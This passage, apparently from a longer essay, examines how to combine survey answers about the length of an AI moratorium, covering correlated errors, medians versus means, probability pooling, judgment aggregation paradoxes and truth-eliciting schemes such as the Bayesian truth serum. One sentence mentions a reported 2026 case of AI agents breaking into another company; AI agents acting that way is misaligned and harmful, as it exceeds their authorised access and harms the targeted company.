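The identity doesn't prove that a more diverse group is more accurate, though some people read it that way. As Reia and Fontanari (2020) point out in *Wisdom of crowds*, the estimates can't spread out while the individual errors stay the same. If the answer is 6 and the third person says 22 instead of 10, the variance rises from 14 to 86, but the squared error of the average also rises, from 1 to 9. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example in which diversity slightly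 more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold. Krogh and Vedelsby, who derived the identity for groups of neural networks in the 1990s, wanted the networks to disagree, but only if each one stayed as accurate as before. Recruiting respondents with unusual views on a moratorium helps on the same condition.

Reia and Fontanari also tested averages on thousands of sets of forecasts that professional economists had made for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The average beat every individual forecaster less than 2% of the time, and it beat most of them less than 70% of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the forecasters disagreed more. They conclude that the wisdom of crowds doesn't deserve its reputation. That seems a little harsh, since a reader who can't tell in advance which economist will be right still does better, on average, using the mean than picking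 an economist at random, though the advantage is much smaller than the ox example suggests.

### When a majority is likely to be right

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a five-year halt would make a catastrophe less likely, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that a majority can be much more or less accurate than each individual voter, even in a small group. If 101 independent voters are each right with probability 0.6, their majority will be right about 98% of the time, and if the probability is 0.4, about 2% of the time.

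The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists the theorem's assumptions. The question must have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong, and one voter's being right must not change the probability that another is right.

A pollster can probably satisfy the first assumption by asking about a stated aim and date. She can't check the second, because nobody has tried the halt and counted how many respondents were right. People may well do better than chance on yes-or-no questions in general, but that wouldn't show they do on this one. The third assumption, that votes are independent, is almost certainly false even with secret ballots, since people who have never met can make the same mistake after reading the same article. The pollster can still estimate how dependent the votes are by asking respondents where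 they get their information and checking whether they make the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which the evidence everyone shares may be misleading. Suppose today's evidence about AI has a 70% chance of pointing the right way, and each person is right with probability 0.6 if it does and 0.4 if it doesn't. A majority of 101 people is then right about 69% of the time, and a majority of a million people is right only about 70% of the time, because adding voters doesn't correct misleading evidence.

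### Errors that respondents share

The same limit applies to averages. Let σ² be the variance of one person's error, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average of n answers is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

As n grows, (1 − ρ) ÷ n shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same. If the correlation ρ is 0.2, ten respondents carry as much information as 3.6 independent ones, a hundred as much as 4.8, and a thousand as much as about five. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general ceiling as 1 ÷ ρ. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand respondents carry only as much information as about ten independent ones.

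ρ is hard to estimate for a poll about a moratorium, but 0.2 is plausible. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured it for ten AI models picking the better of two answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so a unanimous verdict from all ten was worth about 3.5 independent opinions. Using models from different families didn't eliminate the correlation. People may differ from one another more than language models do, though AI researchers who follow the same few laboratories may differ less than they think.

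Shared bias is a constant tendency to err in one direction, and no number of respondents reduces it at all. Suppose that everyone leans three years too high, that individual errors around that bias are typically five years, and that ρ is 0.2. The expected squared error of the average is the squared bias plus the variance:

3² + 5² × [0.2 + 0.8 ÷ n]

With ten respondents, the mean squared error is 16, for a typical error of 4 years. With a thousand, it is about 14, for a typical error of 3.7 years. The 990 extra interviews reduce the typical error by about three months.

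Among AI experts, correlated error could come from a much-cited paper that overstates how quickly algorithms improve, or from a benchmark that makes every new model look better than it is. Bias could come from the hopes or fears that drew the experts to their jobs.

Members of the public get much of their information from the same news stories. When OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its agents had broken into another company, millions of people may have revised their estimates in the same direction, and any exaggeration or understatement in the coverage would have shifted their errors together. A leading question also biases the average, because everyone in the sample reads it. Experts and the public share some biases. Todd found that AI experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimated recent AI progress, so an average across the three groups would still have been too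 low.

Discussion can make the average estimate less accurate even when it makes each person better informed. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues in which people who saw one another's estimates gave more similar answers, and notes that this can worsen the crowd's performance. Suppose that a day of discussion reduces the typical individual error from 5 years to 4 but raises ρ, the correlation between errors, from 0.2 to 0.5. With 100 unbiased participants, the typical error of the average rises from 2.3 years to 2.8. The organisers of an assembly or a Delphi panel should therefore collect everyone's private estimates before sharing any, and publish the averages from before and after discussion.

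Experts may also fall into camps whose members resemble one another. According to *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021), the best estimate then comes from averaging within each camp and taking a weighted average of the results. If 90 conference researchers give answers averaging one year and ten safety researchers give answers averaging ten, the plain average is 1.9 years. But if the members of each camp all made the same error, each camp would count as one opinion, and the average would be 5.5 years. To choose between these figures, the pollster would need to know how much the members of each camp copy one another, and she usually doesn't.

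### Seven answers about the length of a pause

The choice between a mean and a median matters most when a few answers are much larger than the rest. Suppose seven people give their best estimates of how long a pause should last, in years: 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 10 and 50. The table shows the results of combining these answers under three rules, and how each result changes if the person whose true estimate is 10 says 100 instead.

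| Rule | Honest answers | 100 in place of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.1 years | 21.9 years |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answers | 2.7 years | 10.7 years |
| Median | 1 year | 1 year |

One respondent supplies almost four-fifths of the honest mean. Galton disliked averages for this reason. His biographer Karl Pearson, in *Statistical Investigations*, quotes his complaint that they give "cranks" voting power in proportion to their crankiness. Galton wanted juries to use the median when setting damages and councils to use it when setting grants. He observed in *The Ballot-Box* (1907) that removing one answer shifts the median by only half a place in the ranking, but can greatly change the mean of a small group. He also argued for the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of voters thinks any other figure is too high or too low.

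The answer of 50 years may be reasonable, though, since Denkenberger's example implied a pause of around 30 years. If the three people who gave the longest answers had studied the subject and changed them to 40, 40 and 50 years, the median would still be one year, because the median limits the influence of extreme answers even when they are well informed.

The mean is more precise than the median when errors are symmetrical and extreme answers are rare. If errors follow a bell curve, a pollster using the median needs about 57% more respondents to get the same precision. In Galton's own contest, the mean was 11 pounds closer to the true weight than the median was. But pause lengths can't go below zero and have no upper limit, so the errors are unlikely to be symmetrical, and the median is usually the safer choice for a single headline figure. The pollster should also publish the full list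 of answers, which here would show that five of the seven respondents want some pause and that the median among those five is two years.

### Why exaggeration doesn't move the median

If the pollster reports a mean, respondents who expect the result to influence policy have a reason to exaggerate. When the person who believes the pause should last ten years answers honestly, the mean is 9.1, but she could raise it to exactly ten by answering 16.5. Answering 100 would push the mean past the ten years she wants. If the others guess what she is doing, those who want a short pause will answer zero, and the mean will mostly measure who exaggerated more.

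She can't do this to the median, because her answer is already above it and raising her answer further wouldn't change it. She could move the median only by answering less than one year, which would move it further from the result she wants.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, assumed single-peaked preferences, as Black did, and had each person report only a favourite option. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result she prefers by reporting a false favourite. Moulin proved that every strategy-proof rule takes a median if it treats people equally and never picks an option when another would suit someone better and nobody worse. The median can include fixed ballots as well as the real ones, as long as there are fewer fixed ballots than voters. For instance, a government that wanted a presumption against pausing could add two fixed ballots at zero to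 the seven answers above. The result would fall from one year to six months, and still nobody could gain by lying.

The theorem applies only to preferences of a certain shape, so it doesn't cover someone who ranks a six-month pause below both a twelve-month pause and no pause. Economists call such preferences single-dipped if the options get better in both directions from the worst one. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) gives the example of deciding where to put a prison, which people want far from home in any direction. If the median is likely to be six months, a respondent who likes that option least might do better by pretending to want no pause. Moulin also doubted that his result would extend easily to two dimensions, and a moratorium has at least two, since governments have to choose a limit on training runs as well as a length. Even where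 the theorem applies, it deals only with lying, so honest respondents who have all read the same bad article can still produce a bad median.

### Combining probabilities

Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe without a halt at 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 20.3% and the median is 10%. Forecasters often prefer a third method, the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Multiplying them gives 1/891, whose cube root is about 0.104. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.104 ÷ 1.104, or 9.4%.

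The argument for using odds is that very small or very large probabilities carry information that a plain average obscures. An expert who says 0.01% is claiming to have far stronger evidence than one who says 1%. If the most optimistic of the three changed her answer from 1% to 0.01%, the mean would fall only from 20.3% to 20.0%, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 9.4% to 2.2%.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* disagrees. Its first example is a person who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance is the average, 5.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. The geometric method gives absurd results when one expert is wildly overconfident. If one expert puts the chance of human extinction at 50% and another puts it at one in a trillion, the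 method gives about one in a million.

The choice of averaging rule can therefore determine how worried respondents appear to be about AI risk. A substantial minority of very worried respondents keeps the plain mean high, so campaigners for a moratorium have a reason to quote it, and their opponents have a reason to quote the median. For one extinction question in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean was more than three times the median.

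On questions with known answers, the averaging rules perform almost equally well. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Across 899 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, when recent forecasts counted for more, the average score was 0.116 for the geometric mean of the odds, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. When all forecasts counted equally, the scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the rule did. The same ranking may not hold for AI catastrophe, where the probabilities vary far more widely and nobody can look up the outcome.

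### When to push the pooled forecast further

All three rules give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, which can be too cautious when people know different things. Suppose two analysts begin with the same 80% chance that inspectors could find every large data centre in China, or odds of 4 to 1. Each then sees a different piece of evidence that doubles the odds to 8 to 1, so each reports 89%. Any average of their reports is also 89%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would double the odds twice, to 16 to 1, and report 94%.

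This example is adapted from *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), which uses a different setting. The paper also shows how to overcorrect. Multiplying the two reported odds gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%, which is too high because it counts the analysts' shared starting point twice.

Forecasters call the correction extremizing. They raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the probability away from 50%. In the example, a power of 4/3 turns 8 to 1 into the correct 16 to 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) reports that extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. It also explains that if both forecasters are repeating the same evidence, the geometric mean of the odds is already exact, and extremizing treats one piece of evidence as two.

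Extremizing, which raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, is hard to justify for expert estimates of AI risk. Researchers who have read the same papers don't bring much independent evidence, and nobody can tune the power on past AI catastrophes. The right adjustment also depends on the probability the experts started from. A power of 1.5 normally pushes an estimate away from 50%, so the pooled 9.4% from the three experts falls to 3.2%. But if they all started from 5%, their evidence has on balance made them more worried, and the same power should push the estimate away from 5%, raising it to 12.7%. A pollster who doesn't know where her respondents started can't tell whether to adjust the pooled estimate up or down.

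### No outcome will reveal the right length

Tournament organisers can compare these methods because the events eventually happen or don't. A pollster who asks how long an AI pause should last can't do this, because finding the best length would require rerunning history with every other length and comparing the results. If governments halt large training runs for five years and no catastrophe follows, the halt may have prevented one or been unnecessary. If a catastrophe happens two years after the halt ends, a longer halt might have prevented it or only delayed it.

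The most serious objection to averaging people's answers about the length of a moratorium is that nobody can observe their errors. The case for averaging depends on those errors centring on the truth. Given a stated aim, a correct length may exist, and the average may even be close to it. But the crowd could be wrong by ten years without anybody finding out, and respondents never get the correction that regular competitors in weight-guessing contests at cattle shows received.

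Supporters of averaging can reply that an opinion about a pause depends on many smaller questions whose answers will become known. These include how much computing power it will take in 2028 to match today's best model, how many months behind the leading Chinese company will be, and whether AI systems will complete a given kind of research task by the end of next year. The pollster can ask these questions alongside the one about the pause, score the forecasts as the outcomes become known, and give more weight to respondents who did well. If errors are independent and unbiased, the ideal weight is inversely proportional to a person's average squared error, so someone whose errors are typically half as large gets four times the weight.

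A median can be weighted too. Suppose the two people who recommended pauses of 2 and 10 years have earned double weight. The seven answers then count as nine, and the median rises from one year to two.

Scoring the linked questions would also test the assumptions behind the average. If respondents repeatedly miss in the same direction, as people did when they forecast AI progress, the pollster can warn readers of a shared bias. If certain respondents' errors always rise and fall together, she can estimate ρ and stop presenting a thousand answers as independent opinions.

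However, good records take a long time to establish. Suppose one forecaster gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and another gets 60%. The weaker forecaster will match or beat the stronger one about 30% of the time over 20 independent questions, and about 2% of the time over 200. But questions about AI are not independent. If progress is faster than most people expect, everyone who predicted rapid progress will do well on 20 questions at once, including those who predicted it out of excitement rather than good judgment. Metaculus's in-house forecast, which gave better forecasters more weight, did slightly better than the simple rules on past questions but later fell behind.

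Skill in one area may not carry over to another, so the pollster can score respondents separately on each subject. But respondents also have to judge how much each extra year of safety research would lower the chance of a catastrophe, and no result in the next year or two will show who judged it well. The best pause length also depends on how much risk people will accept in exchange for earlier benefits, which forecasting records don't measure. The pollster can reasonably use these records to weight estimates of when dangerous systems will arrive. For the length of the pause, she should publish both the weighted and unweighted medians so readers can see how much the weighting changes the answer.

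## Combining beliefs and values, and rewarding honest answers

Two people can both recommend a two-year halt for very different reasons. One thinks a catastrophe is likely but doubts that governments could sustain a halt for longer than two years. The other thinks governments would comply for decades, but she considers the danger small and would give up only two years of medical progress to reduce it. A legislator who sees only their average answer of two years can't tell that they disagree about both the danger and how long governments would comply.

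An opinion about a moratorium usually depends on three factual beliefs: how likely a catastrophe is without a pause, whether a pause would hold, and how much would be lost by delaying. It also depends on values, such as how much risk is acceptable in return for earlier benefits and how much weight to give future generations. Evidence can't show that someone cares too little about them, but it can correct factual beliefs. For example, if inspectors failed to find a large data centre in a trial, people who trusted inspections should reconsider.

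A pollster who records only the final answers can't tell whether a change came from respondents' beliefs or their values. Suppose the median recommended length of a moratorium falls from three years to one between two polls. Respondents may have heard about better safety tests, or they may have become less willing to wait for new medicines. A safety agency could check whether the tests are as good as respondents think, but it has no special authority on how long people should wait for a cure.

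### Majorities that contradict each other

Asking about each belief separately creates a new problem, because majority views can contradict each other even when nobody's own views do. Suppose everyone agrees that the government should pause AI if the risk is high and a pause is enforceable, and otherwise should not. The respondents fall into three groups of equal size:

| Share of respondents | Is the risk high? | Is a pause enforceable? | Should the government pause? |
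|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two-thirds believe that the risk is high, and two-thirds believe that a pause is enforceable. Together those beliefs imply that there should be a pause, which two-thirds reject. A campaigner for a pause could truthfully cite the majorities for each belief, and an opponent could cite the majority against pausing.

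Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid and most may find that the defendant broke it, yet most also find that he owes nothing. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) discusses the general version, known as the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit had proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always avoid it while meeting a few modest conditions. The rule must accept any combination of consistent opinions, count everyone equally, and decide every proposition in the same way, using only people's opinions on that proposition. A pollster who wants a consistent result has to drop one of these conditions, usually by either deriving the conclusion from the majority's views on the premises or using only the majority's view on the conclusion.

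Asking for numbers doesn't solve the problem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's number of workers, its output per worker and its total output. Each expert's total equals their number of workers times their output per worker. But the median number of workers times the median output per worker is €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. Using averages instead of medians also gives two different totals.

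The gap can be large enough to reverse a decision about a halt. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% and thinks a halt would remove 2% of that risk, while another puts the risk at 2% and thinks a halt would remove 50% of it. Both expect a halt to lower the risk by one percentage point. A third person answers 20% to both questions, which implies a reduction of four points. If all three think a halt is justified only if it lowers the risk by at least two points, two of them will oppose it. But the median answer to each question is 20%, and multiplying the two medians gives a reduction of four points, which would justify a halt.

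### Whether to count premises or conclusions

The best argument for combining opinions on the premises is that it can be far more accurate. Suppose the risk is high and a pause is enforceable, and each of 101 respondents independently has a 60% chance of being right about each premise. The majority will be right on both premises about 96% of the time. But only about 36% of respondents will be right about both, so a direct vote on the pause will almost always reject it. If only one premise is true, a pause is a mistake, and either method will avoid it at least 98% of the time. A direct vote is therefore biased towards "no", because anyone who rejects even one premise will oppose the pause.

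A government that relies on the premises can also explain its decision and tell when to revisit it. If inspections fail, officials can see which part of the case no longer holds. The pollster can also put each question to the people who know most about it, such as arms-control specialists for enforcement, and let the public judge how much risk is acceptable.

But the pollster's list may leave out premises that matter. A respondent might accept that the risk is high and a pause enforceable, and still oppose a pause because her daughter needs a treatment that AI could help to find. That reason affects her conclusion but not her answers on the two premises. The result also depends on how the pollster divides up the case. If the pollster merged the two premises into "A pause would prevent a serious danger", only a third of respondents would accept it, and the majority for the premises would disappear.

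Counting premises also gives people a reason to lie. The respondents who think the risk is high but a pause unenforceable don't want a pause, so if they know the premises will decide the matter, they can claim that the risk is low. Only a third of respondents will then say the risk is high, and the government won't pause. In a direct vote on the pause, they could get the same result by answering honestly.

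The premises usually give the better estimate, provided that the list of them is nearly complete. The conclusion matters more to a government that has to win a vote, since two-thirds of voters would oppose the pause, each for a sensible reason. The pollster can serve both purposes by publishing how many people hold each combination of beliefs. Percentages for each premise aren't enough, because the same two-thirds of respondents might accept both premises, and then most people would want a pause.

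### Doom and acceptable risk on the Effective Altruism Forum

A small poll from 2025 looks like a real case of this conflict. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, Denkenberger asked forum users what they would count as doom, how likely several disasters were if someone built AGI, and what probability of doom would make developing AGI unacceptable. The median estimate for a catastrophe with mass loss of life was 15%. About 80% of respondents did not count loss of human control alone as doom, so he took the median probability of doom to be 15%. The median probability of doom at which respondents considered developing AGI unacceptable was 1%.

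Together, these medians imply that nobody should build AGI now, because the estimated risk is 15 times the level that respondents called unacceptable. But the median answer in the forum's policy poll was milder, either strict regulation or a pause triggered by some danger sign.

The samples are far too small to show that forum users contradict themselves. The policy poll had 39 votes, but only 12 people estimated the chance of mass deaths, and only five to seven answered the question about acceptable risk. One of them chose 80%. If five people answered 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 60% and 80%, for example, removing the two lowest answers would raise the median from 1% to 60%. The respondents also differed from poll to poll, and Denkenberger thinks a few came from LessWrong.

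Even if the same people had answered every question, the medians could conflict without anyone being inconsistent. Suppose one person puts the chance of doom at 15% and would accept up to 20%, another puts it at 0.5% and would accept up to 1%, and a third puts it at 30% and would accept up to 1%. Two of the three would go ahead with AGI, although the median estimate is 15% and the median acceptable risk is 1%.

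The 15% is uncertain because it comes from a question about mass loss of life. Denkenberger's 11 candidate definitions of doom ranged from a catastrophe of suffering to a world in which everyone is much better off but less equal. Someone who counts only extinction as doom should assign doom a lower probability than to an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

Respondents may also have made different assumptions about policy. The person who chose 80% wanted developers to build AGI and then pause before superintelligence, but did not know how to account for that pause in the answer. *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong discussion about whether to stop quoting such probabilities, includes a proposal to ask about the chance of doom if companies build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. One participant objects that companies won't use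 present techniques, and that much of the disagreement is about whether newer ones will be good enough. A forum user could put the risk from AGI at 15% on the current course, expect a pause at a danger sign to reduce that risk to below 1%, and see no need to stop today.

Commenters also disagreed over the word "unacceptable." One said that naming an acceptable probability of extinction means naming how many people one is willing to kill on average, and that no benefit could make the answer moral. Someone replied that by this standard even a 0.01% chance is monstrous, since it corresponds to about a million expected deaths, and asked about the billions of people who might die in the coming decades without AGI's help. Someone who agrees with the first commenter may be stating a limit on what a company is allowed to do to other people, rather than judging which policy would turn out best.

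### A simple rule for pausing

The reply treats acceptable risk as something to calculate by comparing expected values, which means multiplying each possible gain or loss by its probability. Suppose a respondent is judging a five-year halt and measures every gain and loss in percentage points of extinction risk. The expected gain from the halt is

h × (r × f − c) − (1 − h) × d

where r is the risk without a halt, f is the share of that risk a successful halt would remove, and h is the chance that the halt holds. The cost of the delay, c, is the increase in extinction risk that she would consider equally bad. The harm from a failed halt is d, for example because a less careful company takes the lead.

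If she puts r at 15%, f at 20%, h at 50%, and c and d at one point each, the expected gain is 0.5 × (3 − 1) − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points, so she should favour the halt. The table shows how the gain changes when only one input changes.

| Input | Starting value | Gain with a low value | Gain with a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without a halt (r) | 15% | −0.5 at 5% | +2.0 at 30% |
| Share of risk removed (f) | 20% | −0.6 at 5% | +2.8 at 50% |
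| Chance the halt holds (h) | 50% | −0.4 at 20% | +1.4 at 80% |
| Harm if it fails (d) | 1 point | +1.0 at 0 points | −0.5 at 3 points |
| Cost of delay (c) | 1 point | +0.9 at 0.2 points | −4.0 at 10 points |

Each input can reverse the answer, but the harm from delay, c, has the largest effect and depends heavily on the respondent's values. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a five-year delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. A respondent who cares only about people alive today would set c at about 0.4 points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, c would be about 1.9 points, and the gain from the halt would almost vanish.

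If she also cares about future people, expects a hundred times as many of them as are alive now, and counts them equally, those same deaths are worth only about 0.02 points. But she then has to consider whether a temporary halt might become permanent, as Denkenberger also asked his respondents to do. If there is a 5% chance of that, and a future without AGI would be half as good, the expected harm from the halt rises by 2.5 points, and the halt does more harm than good. If the chance is 20%, the expected harm rises by 10 points. Two people who care equally about future generations can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether governments would ever lift a halt.

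If a failed halt would be useless but harmless, so that d is zero, then h, the chance that the halt holds, changes the size of the gain but can't turn a good policy into a bad one. People who oppose a halt because it might collapse need to explain what damage the collapse would do.

The rule also suggests why Denkenberger's question about unacceptable risk was so hard to answer. The level of risk that justifies a halt depends on how much of that risk the halt would remove. With the starting values, the respondent should favour a halt if the risk without one is above 10%. That threshold falls to 4% if the halt would remove half the risk, and rises to 40% if it would remove only a twentieth.

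A pollster could ask each respondent for these inputs, calculate the policy they imply, and compare it with the policy she says she supports. If the inputs imply a halt but she opposes one, a follow-up question might reveal something the rule leaves out, such as a belief that governments have no right to ban research.

### Why respondents may hide what they think

These calculations depend on honest answers, and some respondents have reasons to mislead the pollster. They may exaggerate to raise a mean or deny a premise to block a policy. An employee of an AI company may hide her worries in case her manager sees the answers, and a safety researcher may play down his doubts about a pause because his colleagues all want one. Promising anonymity reduces the fear of exposure but not the wish to influence the result.

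Many people won't put much work into an answer. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that even reporting one's own belief accurately takes effort, and that respondents who aren't paid for accuracy have no financial reason to make that effort.

Pollsters can pay forecasters for accuracy when the outcome will eventually be known. Lehmann describes several kinds of question for which this doesn't work, and a moratorium raises three of the same difficulties. Policymakers rarely learn what would have happened under a policy they rejected. Forecasters may die before their long-term forecasts can be checked. And experts have little use for a payment that arrives after a global catastrophe, so a forecaster who expects to be paid only if humanity survives does best by saying that the risk is zero.

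Paying for accurate answers can still work if there is only some chance of checking them. A pollster could ask what would happen under several limits on training runs and reward accurate forecasts for whichever limit governments adopt, as long as the forecasts don't influence that choice. This would work for questions such as how quickly Chinese companies catch up, but not for whether the limit prevented a catastrophe.

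For the remaining questions, the pollster can compare respondents with one another. The simplest method is to pay people when their answers match, but then they try to guess the most common answer. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture will do better by writing "lynx", because few others will know the species. Similarly, an engineer who knows of an unusual way to hide a data centre would have a reason to leave it out of her estimate.

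Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards people for predicting another group's median answer. Lehmann describes a trial in which 1,284 people made forecasts on ten questions. Those who earned more for predicting superforecasters' answers were more accurate than those who earned nothing for accuracy. The researchers also used the method to estimate how different policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, a question much closer to one about a moratorium.

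The method works best when respondents trust the group whose answers they are predicting. In the 2022 study mentioned earlier, superforecasters thought human extinction from AI was far less likely than AI specialists did. A specialist paid for predicting the superforecasters' answers would have a reason to give a figure as low as theirs, even if she thought they were badly wrong.

### The Bayesian truth serum

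In 2004 Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a more elaborate scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards people for answers that turn out to be more common than others predicted. It has four steps:

1. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each one.
2. The pollster works out each answer's actual share and its average predicted share, using a geometric mean for the predictions.
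3. Each respondent receives an information score, which is the logarithm of the actual share of her answer divided by its predicted share.
4. Each respondent also receives a prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The pollster adds the two scores and pays more for a higher total.

Suppose 60% of respondents say "pause" and 40% say "no pause", but everyone predicted a split of 75% to 25%. Using natural logarithms, those who said "pause" get an information score of ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or about −0.22. Those who said "no pause" get ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.47. Everyone's prediction score is 0.6 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.60) + 0.4 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.40), or about −0.05. Somebody who had predicted 90% for "pause" would have had a prediction score of about −0.31.

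Respondents don't know the results when they answer, so they can't act on the advantage the scheme seems to give opponents of a pause. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A supporter might guess that 80% of respondents favour a pause and expect opponents to guess 65%. She then expects the average prediction to be below 80%, so she thinks "pause" will be more common than predicted. An opponent who guesses 65% expects supporters to guess higher, which would make the average prediction of support too high, so he thinks "no pause" will be more common than predicted. Both therefore expect to earn the most by telling the truth.

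Prelec's proof requires a large sample in which everyone else is honest. It also assumes that respondents have the same background beliefs, and that those who hold the same opinion draw the same lesson from holding it. These conditions are unlikely to hold in a public argument about AI. Someone who has read that people overestimate support for a pause can expect to earn more by pretending to oppose one. Respondents can also agree in advance to lie.

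A payment of a few dollars won't do much to encourage honest answers if the respondent cares about the policy. Lehmann's analysis of these schemes assumes that people care only about the reward, and he notes that political advisers, who want to influence the decision, need different incentives. An employee whose job depends on the next training run also needs different incentives.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding truthful answers that nobody can check, and found that the evidence for them is sparse and generally weak. Most are so complicated that respondents can't see how their answers affect their pay, so the incentive can't work. He doesn't yet recommend them for policy. Pollsters could tell respondents that honest answers earn more, but that would rely on trust, as an ordinary survey already does.

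### The surprisingly popular answer

Comparing answers with predictions can also help a pollster decide which answer is correct. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more common than respondents predicted, even if it isn't the most common one. In the pause example, "no pause" got 40% of the votes when people expected 25%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer despite losing the vote.

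Their own example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everybody to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect to be in the minority. The average predicted share of "yes" answers is therefore very high. The actual share is lower, so the correct answer, "no", is the surprisingly popular one.

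The theory compares the real world with an imaginary one in which the other answer is true. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. Respondents know these percentages but don't know which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% of people will say yes. If the actual share is 60%, it will be lower than the average prediction, which shows that Philadelphia is not the capital. Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence ratings can't always identify the correct answer, because two questions with opposite answers can produce the same votes and ratings.

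They tested the rule on 490 items, counting repeats with different groups. Three groups of between 32 and 51 people judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital. Another 39 people answered 80 general-knowledge questions, 25 dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and two groups judged the prices of 90 artworks. The surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. It reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted fairly even splits and the rule had few chances to overturn a majority.

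A majority vote can count the same information too many times, as it did with the artworks. Art professionals knew that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they tended to guess low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of guessing that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel guessed this only 10% of the time. People asked about AI might also share a rule of thumb, such as "predictions of disaster from new technology are usually wrong", and a majority vote would count it once for every person who used it.

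### From state capitals to policy

The rule has done less well on questions about future events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked people to predict sports results and the 2018 US midterm elections. They used a knowledge test to identify experts in football and politics, and recruited most of the basketball forecasters from fan and betting forums.

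| Events | Forecasters | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Experts | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 elections | All | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 elections | Experts | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule gave no clear benefit for the general samples. It helped slightly with experts, but the gains were 2.5 to 6.5 events (counting a tie as half), which could easily be luck. Forecasts from the statistics site FiveThirtyEight were more accurate in every case.

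An earlier test also proved less promising than first reported. Lee, Danileiko and Vi correct a coding error in their study of 256 football games in *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"*. The surprisingly popular answer was right in 170 games rather than 174, which they describe as slightly worse than the most common prediction. In one game, the method overturned the majority and wrongly picked the Cleveland Browns because 22% of respondents chose them, when respondents had expected 20% to do so.

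Prelec and colleagues suggest that their rule could be used for questions about policies that nobody can test, but they did not try it on any. The rule depends on somebody in the crowd having good evidence. Plenty of people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what a five-year halt to AI development would do. If the available evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer may be wrong too. Prelec and colleagues recommend adding "given current evidence" to such questions, which makes clear that the answer can only show what that evidence supports.

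Values cause a deeper problem because the rule depends on an answer being more common when it is true than when it is false. If 40% of respondents oppose a pause because they don't want to wait for new medicines, they would oppose it whether or not it made a catastrophe less likely. The difference between 40% and the predicted 25% would then show only that people had misjudged one another's wishes.

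Published polls can also distort the predictions. Suppose a newspaper reports 75% support for a pause from a poll with a leading question, and respondents to a fairer poll repeat that figure when they predict each other's answers. If the fairer poll finds 60% support, "no pause" will be surprisingly popular only because of how the first pollster worded the question.

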